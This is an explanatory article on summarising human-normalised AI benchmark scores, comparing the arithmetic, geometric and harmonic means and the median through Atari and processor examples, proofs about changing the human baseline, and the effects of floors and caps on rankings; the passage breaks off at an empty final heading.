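# Geometric mean or median: summarising benchmark scores measured against human performance

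## How a human-normalised score is built and summarised

A human-normalised score expresses an AI system's result on a task relative to human performance on the same task. Designers of benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare AI systems, use such scores when the tasks share no common unit, as in a set of video games that each count points differently. A benchmark of a hundred games gives each system a hundred normalised scores, which the designers reduce to a single summary number to rank systems or report progress. The usual summaries are the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average), the median (the middle score) and the geometric mean (an average that works on ratios). Normalised scores can range from zero to a hundred times the human level, and when they vary this much, the three summaries can differ widely.

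### Why raw scores do not add up

Much of the practice comes from research on old arcade-style games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented software that lets a program play hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console. Comparing scores across games was a problem from the start, because each game keeps score on its own scale. In two extreme cases given in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021), the scale runs from −21 to 21 in Pong and from 0 to 999,900 in Chopper Command.

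Two well-known agents show the effect on a total. DQN (deep Q-network) is a Google DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. Double DQN is a later variant that reduces DQN's overestimates of how much its actions are worth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists raw scores for both. DQN scored 6,687 in Chopper Command and 18.9 in Pong, while Double DQN scored 4,653 and a perfect 21. DQN leads by about 2,000 points when the two games are summed. Pong's whole range of 42 points is less than 1% of either agent's Chopper Command score, so ranking agents by the sum effectively ranks them by Chopper Command alone.

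Bellemare and colleagues addressed this problem by picking a low and a high reference score for each game and measuring where the agent's score falls between them: (score − low) / (high − low). They tried several references, including random play and the scores of the competing programs. Two versions that use a human reference are relevant here.

### Two normalisations

The simpler one is a plain ratio:

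normalised score = 100 × raw score / human median

The human median is the middle score of the people who tried the task. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score systems on a hundred small games modelled on popular titles. For each game, the paper divides the system's score by the human median, multiplies by 100, and keeps the result between 1 and 10,000. A system that scores 30 points where the median player scores 120 gets a 25.

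Atari researchers subtract the score of random play first:

normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "random" is the average score of a program that presses buttons at random. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), a post on the original DQN results, describes a scale on which random play scores 0 and a professional games tester scores 100. Some papers drop the factor of 100 and write human level as 1.0.

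Tennis shows why the subtraction is used. Players can lose points in that game, and the professional's reference score is −8.9. The raw scores below come from the Double DQN tables. The ratio column applies the plain ratio to them, using the professional's score instead of a median.

| Player in Tennis | Raw score | Plain ratio | Atari form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −23.8 | 267 | 0 |
| Human professional | −8.9 | 100 | 100 |
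| DQN | −2.47 | 28 | 143 |
| Double DQN | 1.70 | −19 | 171 |

Dividing a score by the human median reverses the order of the scores when that median is negative. This plain ratio makes sense only where the median is positive and a score of zero means no progress. Ying and colleagues could use it because they had their games built to a specification under which the score rises as the player advances.

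Subtracting the random score can leave a small denominator, which inflates the result. In Video Pinball, random play earns 16,257 points and the professional earns 17,298, a gap of only 1,041. DQN's 42,684 points are 247% of the human score as a plain ratio, but 2,539% once the random score is subtracted from both. A small denominator can also inflate a loss. In a variant of the test that starts each episode from a position in an expert's game, Double Dunk has a random score of −16.0 and a human score of −14.4. DQN's −21.6 there becomes −5.6 / 1.6, or −350%, and Double DQN's −6.4 becomes +600%.

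In the same variant of the test, random play outscores the human at Video Pinball by 20,452 points to 15,641, which makes the denominator negative. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), a paper on a training method for such agents, takes the absolute value of the denominator so that more points still give a higher normalised score. However, 100 no longer represents human performance, because the human scores −100 and an agent needs 25,263 points to reach +100. The published Double DQN figures follow the same convention. A tuned version of that agent has a mean normalised score of 475 over 49 games, and its score of 7,221 on Video Pinball makes up 31% of the total.

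### What 100 stands for

A score of 100 means that the system equalled the human reference on that task. How impressive that is depends on who the humans were and how they were tested. Ying and colleagues recruited 106 people online, each of whom played ten randomly assigned games once, for two minutes. Each game therefore had only ten or eleven newcomers, so the median itself is uncertain. Researchers can estimate that uncertainty with the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data many times. The Atari reference is a professional, who scored 8,503 points in Asterix. Bellemare and colleagues had also tested a beginner, who averaged 620 in the same game. They warned against relying on human scores, since people often play without trying to maximise the score and bring knowledge to a game that a program lacks.

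Fan also objects to using the professional's scores as the reference, arguing that they understate what people can do, and proposes human world records instead. In *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration*, Fan and Xiao (2022) report that their agent's arithmetic mean over 57 games is 9,620% of the usual human reference. Fan puts the same agent's mean at 154% when it is measured against world records.

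Human scores can differ even when they are credited to the same source. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) gives a human score of 12.1 in Boxing, while the Double DQN tables give 4.3. Both works credit their human scores to Mnih and colleagues, the DQN team, and both give a random score of 0.1. DQN's 71.83 points in Boxing become a human-normalised score of 1,708% with the human score of 4.3, and 598% with 12.1.

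The "median human" who scores 100 on every task in a benchmark is a composite, because designers take the median score on each task separately and a different person may hold it each time. In AI GameStore, nobody played more than ten of the hundred games, so no participant has a result for the whole set. *AgenticVBench* (2026), a video-editing benchmark, builds its reference by taking the median of three editors on each task and then averaging those medians. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in designing AI experiments, uses the best of at least two human attempts on each task, so its composite can be stronger than any expert who contributed to it.

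The "median human" is a composite rather than a person, and this also affects the summary. Suppose three people play three games. The first scores 300, 100 and 20, the second scores 100, 20 and 300, and the third scores 20, 300 and 100. The human median is 100 in every game, but each player's scores have an arithmetic mean of 140 and a geometric mean of 84. A system with a geometric mean of 90 would fall short of the median human's 100 and still be ahead of all three people.

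*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) avoids the composite in a different way. Its framework has a large sample of adults do the same tasks as the system, gives every person and system an overall score on each of ten mental faculties, such as memory or planning-related "executive functions", and reports the share of people the system outperforms. A percentile stops at 100, so no single faculty can dominate the rest. However, it doesn't show how far ahead the system is, and each person has to complete enough tasks to get an overall score. The task scores within each faculty also still have to be summarised, and Burnell and colleagues leave open how to combine them.

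### The means and the median

Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for a system's normalised scores on n tasks. Then:

arithmetic mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

harmonic mean = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

median = the middle score after sorting, or, when n is even, the arithmetic mean of the two middle scores

The geometric mean is easier to compute and think about as the exponential of the average natural logarithm of the scores. Equal distances on a logarithmic scale are equal ratios, so a doubling counts the same whether it is from 6 to 12 or from 1,250 to 2,500. With ten tasks, either doubling raises the geometric mean by about 7%. The arithmetic mean depends on the number of points gained, so the doubling from 1,250 raises it more than two hundred times as much as the doubling from 6. The weakest tasks dominate the harmonic mean, because it averages reciprocals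 and very low scores have large reciprocals.

For positive scores, the harmonic mean never exceeds the geometric mean, and the geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean. All three are equal only when every score is the same. The median has no fixed place in that order. It depends only on the middle one or two scores, not on how far away the others are.

The geometric and harmonic means need positive numbers. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero and leaves the harmonic mean undefined. A negative score has no real logarithm. DQN scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, one of 49 Atari games, so the geometric mean of its scores is 0 however well it did in the other 48. Designers who want a geometric mean therefore set a floor and raise any lower score to it.

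Atari researchers have mostly reported the arithmetic mean and the median, which are often far apart. For DQN, the Double DQN paper gives a mean of 241.1% and a median of 93.5%. Three games (Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout) account for 47% of DQN's summed scores. Fan and Xiao report a mean of 9,620% and a median of 1,146%. As a compromise, some later work, such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), uses the interquartile mean, which is the arithmetic mean of the middle half of the scores.

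### Ten constructed tasks

The ten scores below are invented to make the differences easy to follow. Their spread resembles the AI GameStore results, with several scores near zero and a few above the human level. The human median is 100 on each task.

0, 0.4, 0.8, 6, 12, 18, 25, 40, 150, 2,500

The scores add up to 2,752.2, so the arithmetic mean is 275. The fifth and sixth scores are 12 and 18, so the median is 15.

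For the geometric mean, a floor of 1 sets the three lowest scores to 1. The logarithms of the ten scores are then 0, 0, 0, 1.79, 2.48, 2.89, 3.22, 3.69, 5.01 and 7.82. They add up to 26.91 and average 2.691, so the geometric mean is the exponential of 2.691, or 14.7. With the same floor, the harmonic mean is 3.0, close to the scores on the weakest tasks.

The system scores below the human median on eight of the ten tasks, but its arithmetic mean is 275, nearly three times the human level, because a single task supplies 91% of the total. The median and the geometric mean are both about 15, or roughly a seventh of the human level.

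The median and the geometric mean measure different things, and they agree here because the ratios happen to balance. On a logarithmic scale, the five scores above the median of 15 lie a combined 9.1 units above it, and the five below lie a combined 9.3 units below it after the floor is applied. If the 2,500 became 250, or the 6 became 2, the geometric mean would fall and the median would stay at 15. A different floor would also change the geometric mean, even if the system performed exactly the same.

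Fan describes a dispute of several years among Atari researchers over whether to summarise scores with the mean or the median. A few very high game scores can decide the arithmetic mean. The median, in Fan's view, describes only an agent's mediocre performance, and developers can raise it by tuning for the games near the middle while the best results go unnoticed. Fan advises publishing both, which is sensible for a results table but does not settle which agent ranks higher when the two disagree. The geometric mean uses every score and damps the extremes, but its value at the bottom of the scale depends on a floor that somebody had to choose.

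## Proofs about changing the human baseline

A human-normalised score depends partly on which people took the test, so it matters whether a different group would have changed the ranking of the systems. Computer engineers had the same problem in the 1980s, when they rated processors by timing a set of programs and dividing each time by that of a reference machine. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that the arithmetic mean of such ratios is misleading and recommended the geometric mean instead.

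### Three processors that each come out fastest

One of Fleming and Wallace's examples has three processors and two programs. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, reprints the running times while arguing against their advice. The table adds the means of the ratios for each choice of reference, weighting the two programs equally. Lower figures mean faster processors.

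| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on program 1 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Time on program 2 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Arithmetic mean of ratios to X | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Arithmetic mean of ratios to Y | 1.25 | 1.00 | 2.13 |
| Arithmetic mean of ratios to Z | 1.25 | 2.13 | 1.00 |
| Geometric mean of ratios to any of them | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the arithmetic mean, each processor looks faster when it is the reference. Processor Y takes half as long as processor X on program 1 and twice as long on program 2. With X as the reference, Y's ratios are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so Y looks 25% slower. With Y as the reference, X's ratios are 2 and 0.5, so X looks 25% slower. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases because the halving and doubling cancel.

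The distortion grows with the spread of the ratios. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement, gives an example in which each of two computers appears 5.05 times as fast as the other, depending on which one is the reference. That figure is the arithmetic mean of the ratios 10 and 0.1.

In an AI benchmark, the human median takes the place of the reference machine, so a different group of players could change which system has the highest arithmetic mean.

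### Why the human scores cancel

Write a₁, …, aₙ for system A's raw scores, b₁, …, bₙ for system B's, and h₁, …, hₙ for the human medians, all positive. The geometric mean of A's normalised scores, without the factor of 100, is

(a₁/h₁ × … × aₙ/hₙ)^(1/n) = (a₁ × … × aₙ)^(1/n) / (h₁ × … × hₙ)^(1/n)

B's geometric mean has the same denominator. Dividing one by the other removes it:

geometric mean of A / geometric mean of B = (a₁ × … × aₙ)^(1/n) / (b₁ × … × bₙ)^(1/n)

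The right-hand side contains no human score. *Guidelines for Experimental Algorithmics in Network Analysis* (2019) gives the same identity for running times: the geometric mean of the ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means. Nematallah (2026) concludes in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* that the reference machine used by SPEC, a standard suite of processor tests, is unnecessary for comparing two machines.

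If a benchmark ranks systems by a geometric mean of plain ratios, the human scores don't affect the ranking. They only determine the level, such as whether a system scores 15 or 60 on a scale where 100 is human performance.

No other ordinary summary has this property. Take any summary that ignores the order of the tasks and equals c when every score is c. Suppose also that changing the human medians never alters a ranking or breaks a tie. The proof for three tasks is short:

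1. Let the summary of the scores (x₁, x₂, x₃) be c. These scores then tie with (c, c, c).
2. Changing the human medians multiplies each task's scores by any positive factors we like. Multiply both sides by (x₂, x₃, x₁). The tie survives, so (x₁x₂, x₂x₃, x₃x₁) ties with (cx₂, cx₃, cx₁).
3. The scores (x₂, x₃, x₁) are the original ones in another order, so they also tie with (c, c, c). Multiplying both by c shows that (cx₂, cx₃, cx₁) ties with (c², c², c²).
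4. Repeat the step with the factors (x₃, x₁, x₂). All three scores on the left become x₁x₂x₃, and they tie with (c³, c³, c³).

So c³ = x₁x₂x₃, and c is the geometric mean. The same steps work for any number of tasks. The arithmetic mean, the harmonic mean and the median also do not depend on task order, and they equal the common score when all scores are the same. For each of them, therefore, some change of baseline must alter a ranking or break a tie.

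### How the median changes with the baseline

Suppose system A has raw scores of 1, 3 and 9 on three tasks, and system B scores 2 on each. The table gives A's summary followed by B's for four sets of human medians, on a scale where human level is 1.

| Human medians | Median | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 and 2 | 4.33 and 2.00 | 2.08 and 2.00 | 3.00 and 2.00 |
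| 1, 10, 1 | 1 and 2 | 3.43 and 1.40 | 0.68 and 0.50 | 1.39 and 0.93 |
| 1, 10, 10 | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.73 and 0.80 | 0.55 and 0.29 | 0.65 and 0.43 |
| 10, 1, 1 | 3 and 2 | 4.03 and 1.40 | 0.29 and 0.50 | 1.39 and 0.93 |

When the human medians are all 1, A leads on every summary. Raising the second human median to 10 turns A's scores into 1, 0.3 and 9, and B's into 2, 0.2 and 2. A's median drops from 3 to 1 while B's stays at 2, so B takes the lead although neither system's play has changed. The human baseline affects which task supplies the median score. For A, this was the second task before the change and is the first task after it.

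The order of A and B reverses in the last two rows under the arithmetic mean and the harmonic mean. A's geometric mean is 1.5 times B's in all four rows. The order can also reverse under the interquartile mean because, like the median, it depends on which tasks fall in the middle.

### Errors in the human baseline

Human medians come from small samples, so they contain errors. Suppose the measured median on one task is k times the true one. Every system's geometric mean is then multiplied by the same factor, k^(−1/n), where n is the number of tasks, so the ranking stays the same. If the measured median is double the true value, every geometric mean falls by 0.7% with a hundred tasks and by 6.7% with ten.

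The ranking by medians can change with a much smaller error. In the three-task example, A falls behind B as soon as the second human median rises above 1.5. An error of that size is quite possible with ten players per task, about as many as AI GameStore had. If the natural logarithms of the players' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the human median has a standard error of about 0.40 on that scale, or a factor of 1.5. Independent errors of that size on a hundred tasks mostly offset each other in the geometric mean, leaving a standard error of about 4% that all the systems share.

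One wrong baseline among a hundred tasks won't necessarily change how the median ranks the systems. An error on a task far from the middle usually leaves the median unchanged, whereas it always moves the geometric mean a little. The median's ranking may change when two systems are close and the error falls on tasks near the middle.

Errors in the same direction do not average out. If the players were inattentive and scored 20% below their ability on every task, all the summaries discussed here would be 25% too high for every system. No ranking would change, but a system whose true geometric mean was 80 would seem to have reached the human level. The cancellation therefore applies only to comparisons between systems, not to claims that a system is at, above or below human performance.

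### Where the cancellation fails

The proof assumes that the benchmark only divides by the human score. A floor breaks this assumption. Suppose A scores 1 and 30 on two tasks and B scores 4 and 10, with a human median of 100 on both. The geometric means are 5.5 for A and 6.3 for B. If the first human median were 1,000, the first scores would be 0.1 and 0.4, and a floor of 1 would raise both to 1, erasing B's fourfold advantage on that task. A would still have 5.5, but B would fall to 3.2. A cap can also reverse the ranking when a human median is very low. AI GameStore has both limits, at 1 and 10,000, so its human medians cancel exactly only for systems whose scores all lie between them.

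Subtracting a random-play score, as Atari researchers do, has a more limited effect. The denominator (human − random) is still the same for every system, so the human score cancels when geometric means are compared, as long as every normalised score is positive. For example, raising the disputed human score in Boxing from 4.3 to 12.1, with random play at 0.1, multiplies every agent's normalised score in that game by 0.35. Over 49 games, this lowers the geometric mean by 2.1% for any agent whose normalised scores are all positive. The arithmetic mean falls by a different amount for each agent, about 23 percentage points for DQN and 1.3 for an agent whose normalised Boxing score was 100% before the change.

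The random score does not cancel, because it is also in the numerator. Suppose A scores 22 and 30 on two tasks, B scores 30 and 20, and random play scores 0 on both. A's geometric mean is 5% higher than B's. If random play scored 10 on the first task, A would beat it by 12 and 30, and B would beat it by 20 and 20. A's geometric mean would then be 5% lower than B's.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar formula that uses AI models as references. A weaker model maps to 0 and a stronger one to 1, and the developers replaced the stronger one as their work progressed. According to the report, aggregate scores are directly comparable only when they use the same set of references. Similarly, one system's geometric mean can be divided by another's only if both systems were measured against the same baseline.

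Nematallah gives a case from processor design where each system had its own baseline. Some studies divide a design's speed on several cores by the same design's speed on one core. A faster design may then score worse because it runs into a bottleneck sooner, even if it beats its rival on both one core and several. The equivalent in an AI benchmark would be scoring one model against last year's players and another against this year's.

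### Whether people would score 100

The composite median human scores 100 by construction, but real players need not average 100 on the summary. For the geometric mean, the condition follows from the logarithms. Write s for a player's score on a task and h for the human median on it. The logarithm of the player's geometric mean, with human level as 1, is the average over tasks of log s − log h. Averaging over players as well gives

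average over tasks of (mean log human score − log human median)

People average 100 in this logarithmic sense only if that expression is zero. Players' log scores must therefore average the log of the human median, at least across the whole benchmark. This condition holds when log scores are symmetric around their median, even if a few raw scores are very large. It fails when many players score close to zero and few do much better than the median.

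The table shows what happens with two invented sets of five players. It assumes that every game has the same spread of scores and that a person is equally likely to land in any of the five places each time. Over many games, the person's summaries approach these values:

| The five players' scores | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 50, 100, 200, 1,000 | 100 | 272 | 100 | 37 |
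| 10, 50, 100, 120, 150 | 100 | 86 | 62 | 34 |

The median has an advantage here because it approaches 100 for both sets of players. In the second set, a system with a geometric mean of 80 would fall short of the nominal human level but still beat an ordinary player, whose geometric mean is about 62. These figures depend on people being good at some games and bad at others. If everyone kept the same rank throughout, the middle player would score 100 in every game, and any summary of those scores would also be 100.

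Designers could fix the geometric mean's level by dividing each task's scores by the geometric mean of the players' scores instead of their median. The expression above would then be zero by definition. The ranking of systems would not change, because the baseline cancels when two systems are compared. The new baseline would need a floor for players who score zero, and a few very low human scores would affect it more than they would a median.

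This check does not require anyone to play the whole benchmark. Researchers can average the log scores of the people who played each game and then average the results over games. This method does not work for the median, because a player's median over a hundred games depends on the combination of scores that the same player gets across those games.

### The objection from running time

A ranking that is independent of the reference can still be wrong. Smith calls the geometric mean "consistently wrong" for this reason. He assumes that the best measure of a computer is the time it takes to complete a given amount of work. His main example has two programs of 100 million arithmetic operations each, with speeds in millions of operations per second.

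| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1, seconds | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Program 2, seconds | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total seconds | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Arithmetic mean speed | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean speed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean speed | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

The geometric mean gives the first two computers the same score, although Computer 1 takes nine times as long to finish. The harmonic mean is consistent with total time because it equals total operations divided by total time.

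In this example, no mix of the two programs gives total times in the proportions that the geometric mean implies, so the geometric mean cannot be defended by saying that people may run the programs in other proportions. Computers 1 and 2 take equally long only if program 1 runs a hundred times for every run of program 2, which takes each of them 1,100 seconds. Computer 3 then needs 2,020 seconds and is the slowest, whereas the geometric mean ranks it first.

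Smith also uses Fleming and Wallace's own data to argue against the geometric mean. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the two programs, the arithmetic mean times of X, Y and Z are 28, 38 and 32, so Y is the slowest. The weighted geometric means are 26.4, 23.0 and 30.3, which makes Y the fastest. Smith would add up the times first and divide by a reference afterwards, if at all, which also prevents the reference from changing the ranking.

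Eeckhout renewed the objection in a 2024 article that proposes replacing the geometric mean of speed-ups with a harmonic mean. A speed-up is the old running time divided by the new one. Suppose two programs each take 10 seconds, and a new machine makes one twice as fast and the other ten times as fast. The total running time falls from 20 seconds to 6, an overall speed-up of 3.3. The harmonic mean of 2 and 10 is also 3.3, but their geometric mean is 4.5.

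Nematallah replies to both Smith and Eeckhout that the harmonic mean assumes the programs run back to back. In a test suite, the programs usually represent separate kinds of work, and their lengths are arbitrary. One SPEC program takes 503 seconds on a machine where another takes 113, but that doesn't make it 4.5 times as important. Nematallah chooses a mean by whether absolute or relative changes matter. The harmonic mean of the speeds, weighted by the amount of work, is correct if saving a second is worth the same on every program. The geometric mean is correct if a 10% improvement is worth the same on every program.

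Benchmarks that ask AI systems to speed up software differ on this point. *GSO* (2025) chose the harmonic mean because speed-ups of 0.1 and 1,000 have a geometric mean of 10, even though one test runs ten times slower than before. Their harmonic mean is 0.2. *GSO* also considered a geometric mean with a penalty for uneven results, but the penalty lowered the score for large gains as well as losses. It would also make the results depend on the reference again, because changing the denominators changes how uneven the ratios are.

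*Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) compares the speed of AI-written software repairs using the geometric mean, because swapping the two solutions in a comparison then does not change the conclusion. According to the paper, related work that uses a harmonic mean usually has a fixed expert solution as its reference. The choice of mean can change which model ranks first. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), Hy4-Preview has the highest geometric mean speed-up, at 2.13, but GPT-6 Astra leads on the main score, which ranks models in the same order as a harmonic mean that counts failed or slower attempts as no speed-up.

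Smith's argument carries over to a capability benchmark only if the benchmark's results add up to a meaningful total, as hours spent on a list of jobs or money earned do. A designer who cares about that total should compute it and then divide by the human total. Game scores don't have a meaningful total. Applying Smith's remedy to Atari would bring back the raw point totals that Chopper Command dominates. The harmonic mean of human-normalised game scores doesn't measure a meaningful total either, since nobody completes a fixed number of points in sequence. It is still useful to someone who wants weak tasks to count heavily, but that is a different reason from Smith's.

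Part of the objection still applies to game scores, because a geometric mean allows an enormous score on one task to make up for failure on another, as in GSO's example. A system with human-normalised scores of 10% and 100,000% has a geometric mean of 1,000%, ten times the human level, although it can barely play the first game.

Treating equal ratios as equally valuable also assumes something about how each game awards points. If one game awards points in proportion to the level reached and another in proportion to its square, reaching twice the level doubles the score in the first and quadruples it in the second. Doubling the level in the second game therefore raises the logarithm of the geometric mean by twice as much. Dividing by the human median does not correct this, because it changes only the unit of each game's score.

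## Calculations with outlier tasks and zero scores

Even with a reliable human baseline, one unusual task can determine a benchmark's overall score. Suppose a system scores 0 on 99 tasks and 10,000 on the hundredth. Its arithmetic mean is 100, which is the human level, but its median and interquartile mean are both 0. If the zeros are raised to a floor of 1, the geometric mean is 10,000^(1/100), or about 1.1.

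### How far one task can move a summary

Multiplying one score by k multiplies the geometric mean by k^(1/n), where n is the number of tasks. A tenfold gain on one task raises the geometric mean by 26% with ten tasks and by 2.3% with a hundred. If scores are limited to between 1 and 10,000, as in AI GameStore, one task out of a hundred can raise the geometric mean by at most 9.6%. Raising that task's score from 1 to 10,000 adds about 100 points to the arithmetic mean, and the human level is 100.

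The table again uses the ten constructed scores: 0, 0.4, 0.8, 6, 12, 18, 25, 40, 150 and 2,500. For each summary, it changes the one score that moves that summary furthest, with every score kept between 1 and 10,000.

| Summary | Original | Lowest after one change | Highest after one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 275 | 25.5 | 1,275 |
| Geometric mean | 14.7 | 6.7 | 37.0 |
| Harmonic mean | 3.0 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
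| Median | 15 | 9 | 21.5 |

When one score changes, the median can move only as far as the neighbouring scores, which are usually close to it. But it can jump when the scores fall into two clusters. A system that scores 1 on 50 tasks and 80 on 51 has a median of 80. If one of the 80s drops to 1, the median also drops to 1, while the geometric mean goes from 9.1 to 8.8.

Statisticians measure this kind of sensitivity with the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of the data that, if replaced, could push a summary past any limit. In *The Breakdown Point*, Davies and Gather trace the idea to Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971, and the simpler version for finite samples to Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s. The arithmetic mean of n values has a breakdown point of 1/n, because one bad value can push it past any limit. The median's is about one half, as *Robustness of deepest projection regression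 functional* (2018) explains.

Without a cap, the geometric mean also has a breakdown point of 1/n, since one large enough score can make it arbitrarily large. A score close to zero can likewise bring it close to zero. This counts as breakdown if distance is measured on a logarithmic scale, but the formal definition in *Breakdown and Groups* leaves the choice of distance measure open.

The geometric and arithmetic means have the same breakdown point, but this is misleading because the breakdown point doesn't reflect how extreme the bad value has to be. Suppose a system scores 15 on each of a hundred tasks. Raising one score to 1,515 doubles the arithmetic mean. Doubling the geometric mean would require multiplying that score by 2^100, or about 10^30.

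A floor and a cap on scores rule out such values, so the definition needs adapting, as *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes for bounded quantities in general. One option is to count how many tasks must change for the summary to change tenfold. With limits of 1 and 10,000, moving 25 of a hundred tasks from the floor to the cap raises the geometric mean tenfold, and no smaller number of tasks can do so.

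### What the median ignores

The median resists outliers because it depends only on the middle scores, so it can also miss real progress. If the system in the ten-task example reached the human level on the tasks where it now scores 25 and 40, its median would still be 15.

With the middle scores fixed at 12 and 18, the geometric mean can range from 5.4 to 184 within the same limits. It is lowest when the bottom four scores are 1 and the top four are 18, and highest when the bottom four are 12 and the top four are 10,000. A system with a median of 15 could therefore fail at four tasks in ten or far exceed people at four in ten.

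The median is also more sensitive than the geometric mean to changes in the middle scores. If the score of 18 became 24, the median would rise by 20% and the geometric mean by 3%.

When more than half the scores are zero, the median is zero regardless of the other scores. A system that reaches the human level on 49 of 100 tasks and scores zero on the other 51 has the same median as a system that scores zero on all of them. With a floor of 1, their geometric means are 9.5 and 1.

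### Floors and caps

The geometric mean needs a floor whenever a score is zero, and the choice of floor affects the result. Lowering the floor by a factor of k divides the geometric mean by k^p, where p is the share of tasks with scores at or below the new floor. This holds if no scores lie between the old floor and the new one.

In the ten-task example, floors of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 give geometric means of 14.7, 10.5 and 8.3. Lowering the floor from 0.1 to 0.01 divides the mean by 10^0.1, or 1.26, exactly in line with the rule, because one task in ten scores zero. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 divides the mean by a larger factor, 1.41, because the scores of 0.4 and 0.8 are also no longer raised to 1.

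The effect is larger when a system fails more often. Ying and colleagues found that their models scored below 1% of the human median on 30–40% of the games. If all those scores were zeros, lowering the floor tenfold would divide the geometric means by 2.0 to 2.5.

Fourati (2025) uses a much lower floor in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, which re-analyses the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 in ten areas of cognition, where 100 stands for a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 100 on four of the five parts of general knowledge and zero on the fifth, culture. Fourati's floor of one millionth of the human level gives the five parts a geometric mean of 6.3, whereas a floor of 1% would give 39.8.

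GPT-5 scored zero in one of the ten areas, long-term memory storage. Its arithmetic mean over the ten is 58 and its geometric mean is 16. With a 1% floor, the geometric mean would be about 40. Fourati treats the gap between 58 and 16 as evidence of uneven ability. GPT-5's profile is uneven, but more than half of that gap comes from the choice of floor.

The choice of floor can also determine which system ranks first. Suppose system A scores 30 on nine tasks and zero on the tenth, while system B scores 20 on all ten. With a floor of 1, A's geometric mean is 21.4, ahead of B's 20. With a floor of 0.1, A's falls to 17.0 and B leads. The order changes at a floor of 0.52, and the scores give a designer no basis for choosing a floor above or below that value.

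Caps affect the geometric mean less than the arithmetic mean. The table shows the effect of three caps on the ten constructed scores, with a floor of 1.

| Cap | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 275 | 14.7 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 13.5 | 15 |
| 100 | 30 | 10.3 | 15 |

Capping each task's score at 100 gives a system no credit for outperforming people, so its summary score can reach 100 only if it matches the human median on every task.

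### Chen and Roth's theorem

Economists have the same problem with outcomes such as earnings, which they like to analyse in logarithms but which are zero for some people. A common solution is to use a function such as log(1 + y), which is defined at zero and behaves like the logarithm when y is large. Chen and Roth (2022) prove in *Logs with zeros?* that changing the unit of measurement can change the results of this method without limit.

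Their theorem applies to any function m that is continuous, never decreases, and satisfies m(y)/log(y) → 1 as y grows. It assumes that two groups have different shares of zeros and that the logarithms of their non-zero outcomes have finite averages. If every outcome is multiplied by a, as in a change from dollars to cents, the average difference in m between the groups tends to zero as a shrinks, and its size grows without limit as a increases. A researcher can therefore obtain an effect of any size by choosing the unit.

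The reason is easiest to see for one person, whose outcome is y₀ without a treatment and y₁ with it. If both are positive, m(ay₁) − m(ay₀) is close to log(y₁/y₀) for large a, which doesn't depend on a. If y₀ is zero and y₁ is positive, the difference is roughly log(a) + log(y₁) − m(0), which keeps growing with a. For large values, multiplying every outcome by a therefore changes the average effect by approximately log(a) times the difference in the share of non-zero outcomes with and without the treatment.

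The approximation works well on real data. Chen and Roth replicated ten papers from the *American Economic Review* that used such a function, then multiplied the outcomes by 100. The estimated effect changed by more than 100% in five of them. For one labour-market experiment in South Africa, the estimate rose by 0.252, from 0.201 to 0.453. The treatment had raised the share of non-zero outcomes by 0.055, so the approximation gives a change of log(100) × 0.055, or 0.253.

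The theorem covers floors. With a floor f, the function is m(y) = log(max(y, f)), which meets all the conditions. In a benchmark, the tasks take the place of the people and the two systems take the place of the treatment and its absence. Since

log(max(ay, f)) = log(a) + log(max(y, f/a))

multiplying all the scores by a has the same effect on the comparison as dividing the floor by a. If two systems have different numbers of zeros, a low enough floor can therefore give the one with fewer zeros a lead of any size. In the example of A and B, a floor of 5 × 10⁻¹¹ would make B's geometric mean ten times A's.

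Not every ranking that uses a floor is arbitrary. If two systems have the same number of zeros, changing the floor changes both geometric means by the same factor, as long as the floor stays below all their positive scores. If the numbers of zeros differ slightly, the choice of floor has a modest effect within the range anyone is likely to use. For example, with a hundred tasks and five more zeros for one system than for the other, a tenfold lower floor changes the ratio of their geometric means by 12%. A designer who fixes the floor before seeing any results also can't use it to favour a system.

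Chen and Roth object mainly to reading such results as percentages. When A and B fail on different numbers of tasks, the meaning of "A is 20% better than B" depends on the floor. They accept the average of m as a measure for someone whose preferences actually have that form in that unit. The floor then sets how bad a failure is. With a floor of 1 and a human level of 100, rising from zero to the human level on one task is worth as much as a hundredfold gain on another.

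### Adding a constant

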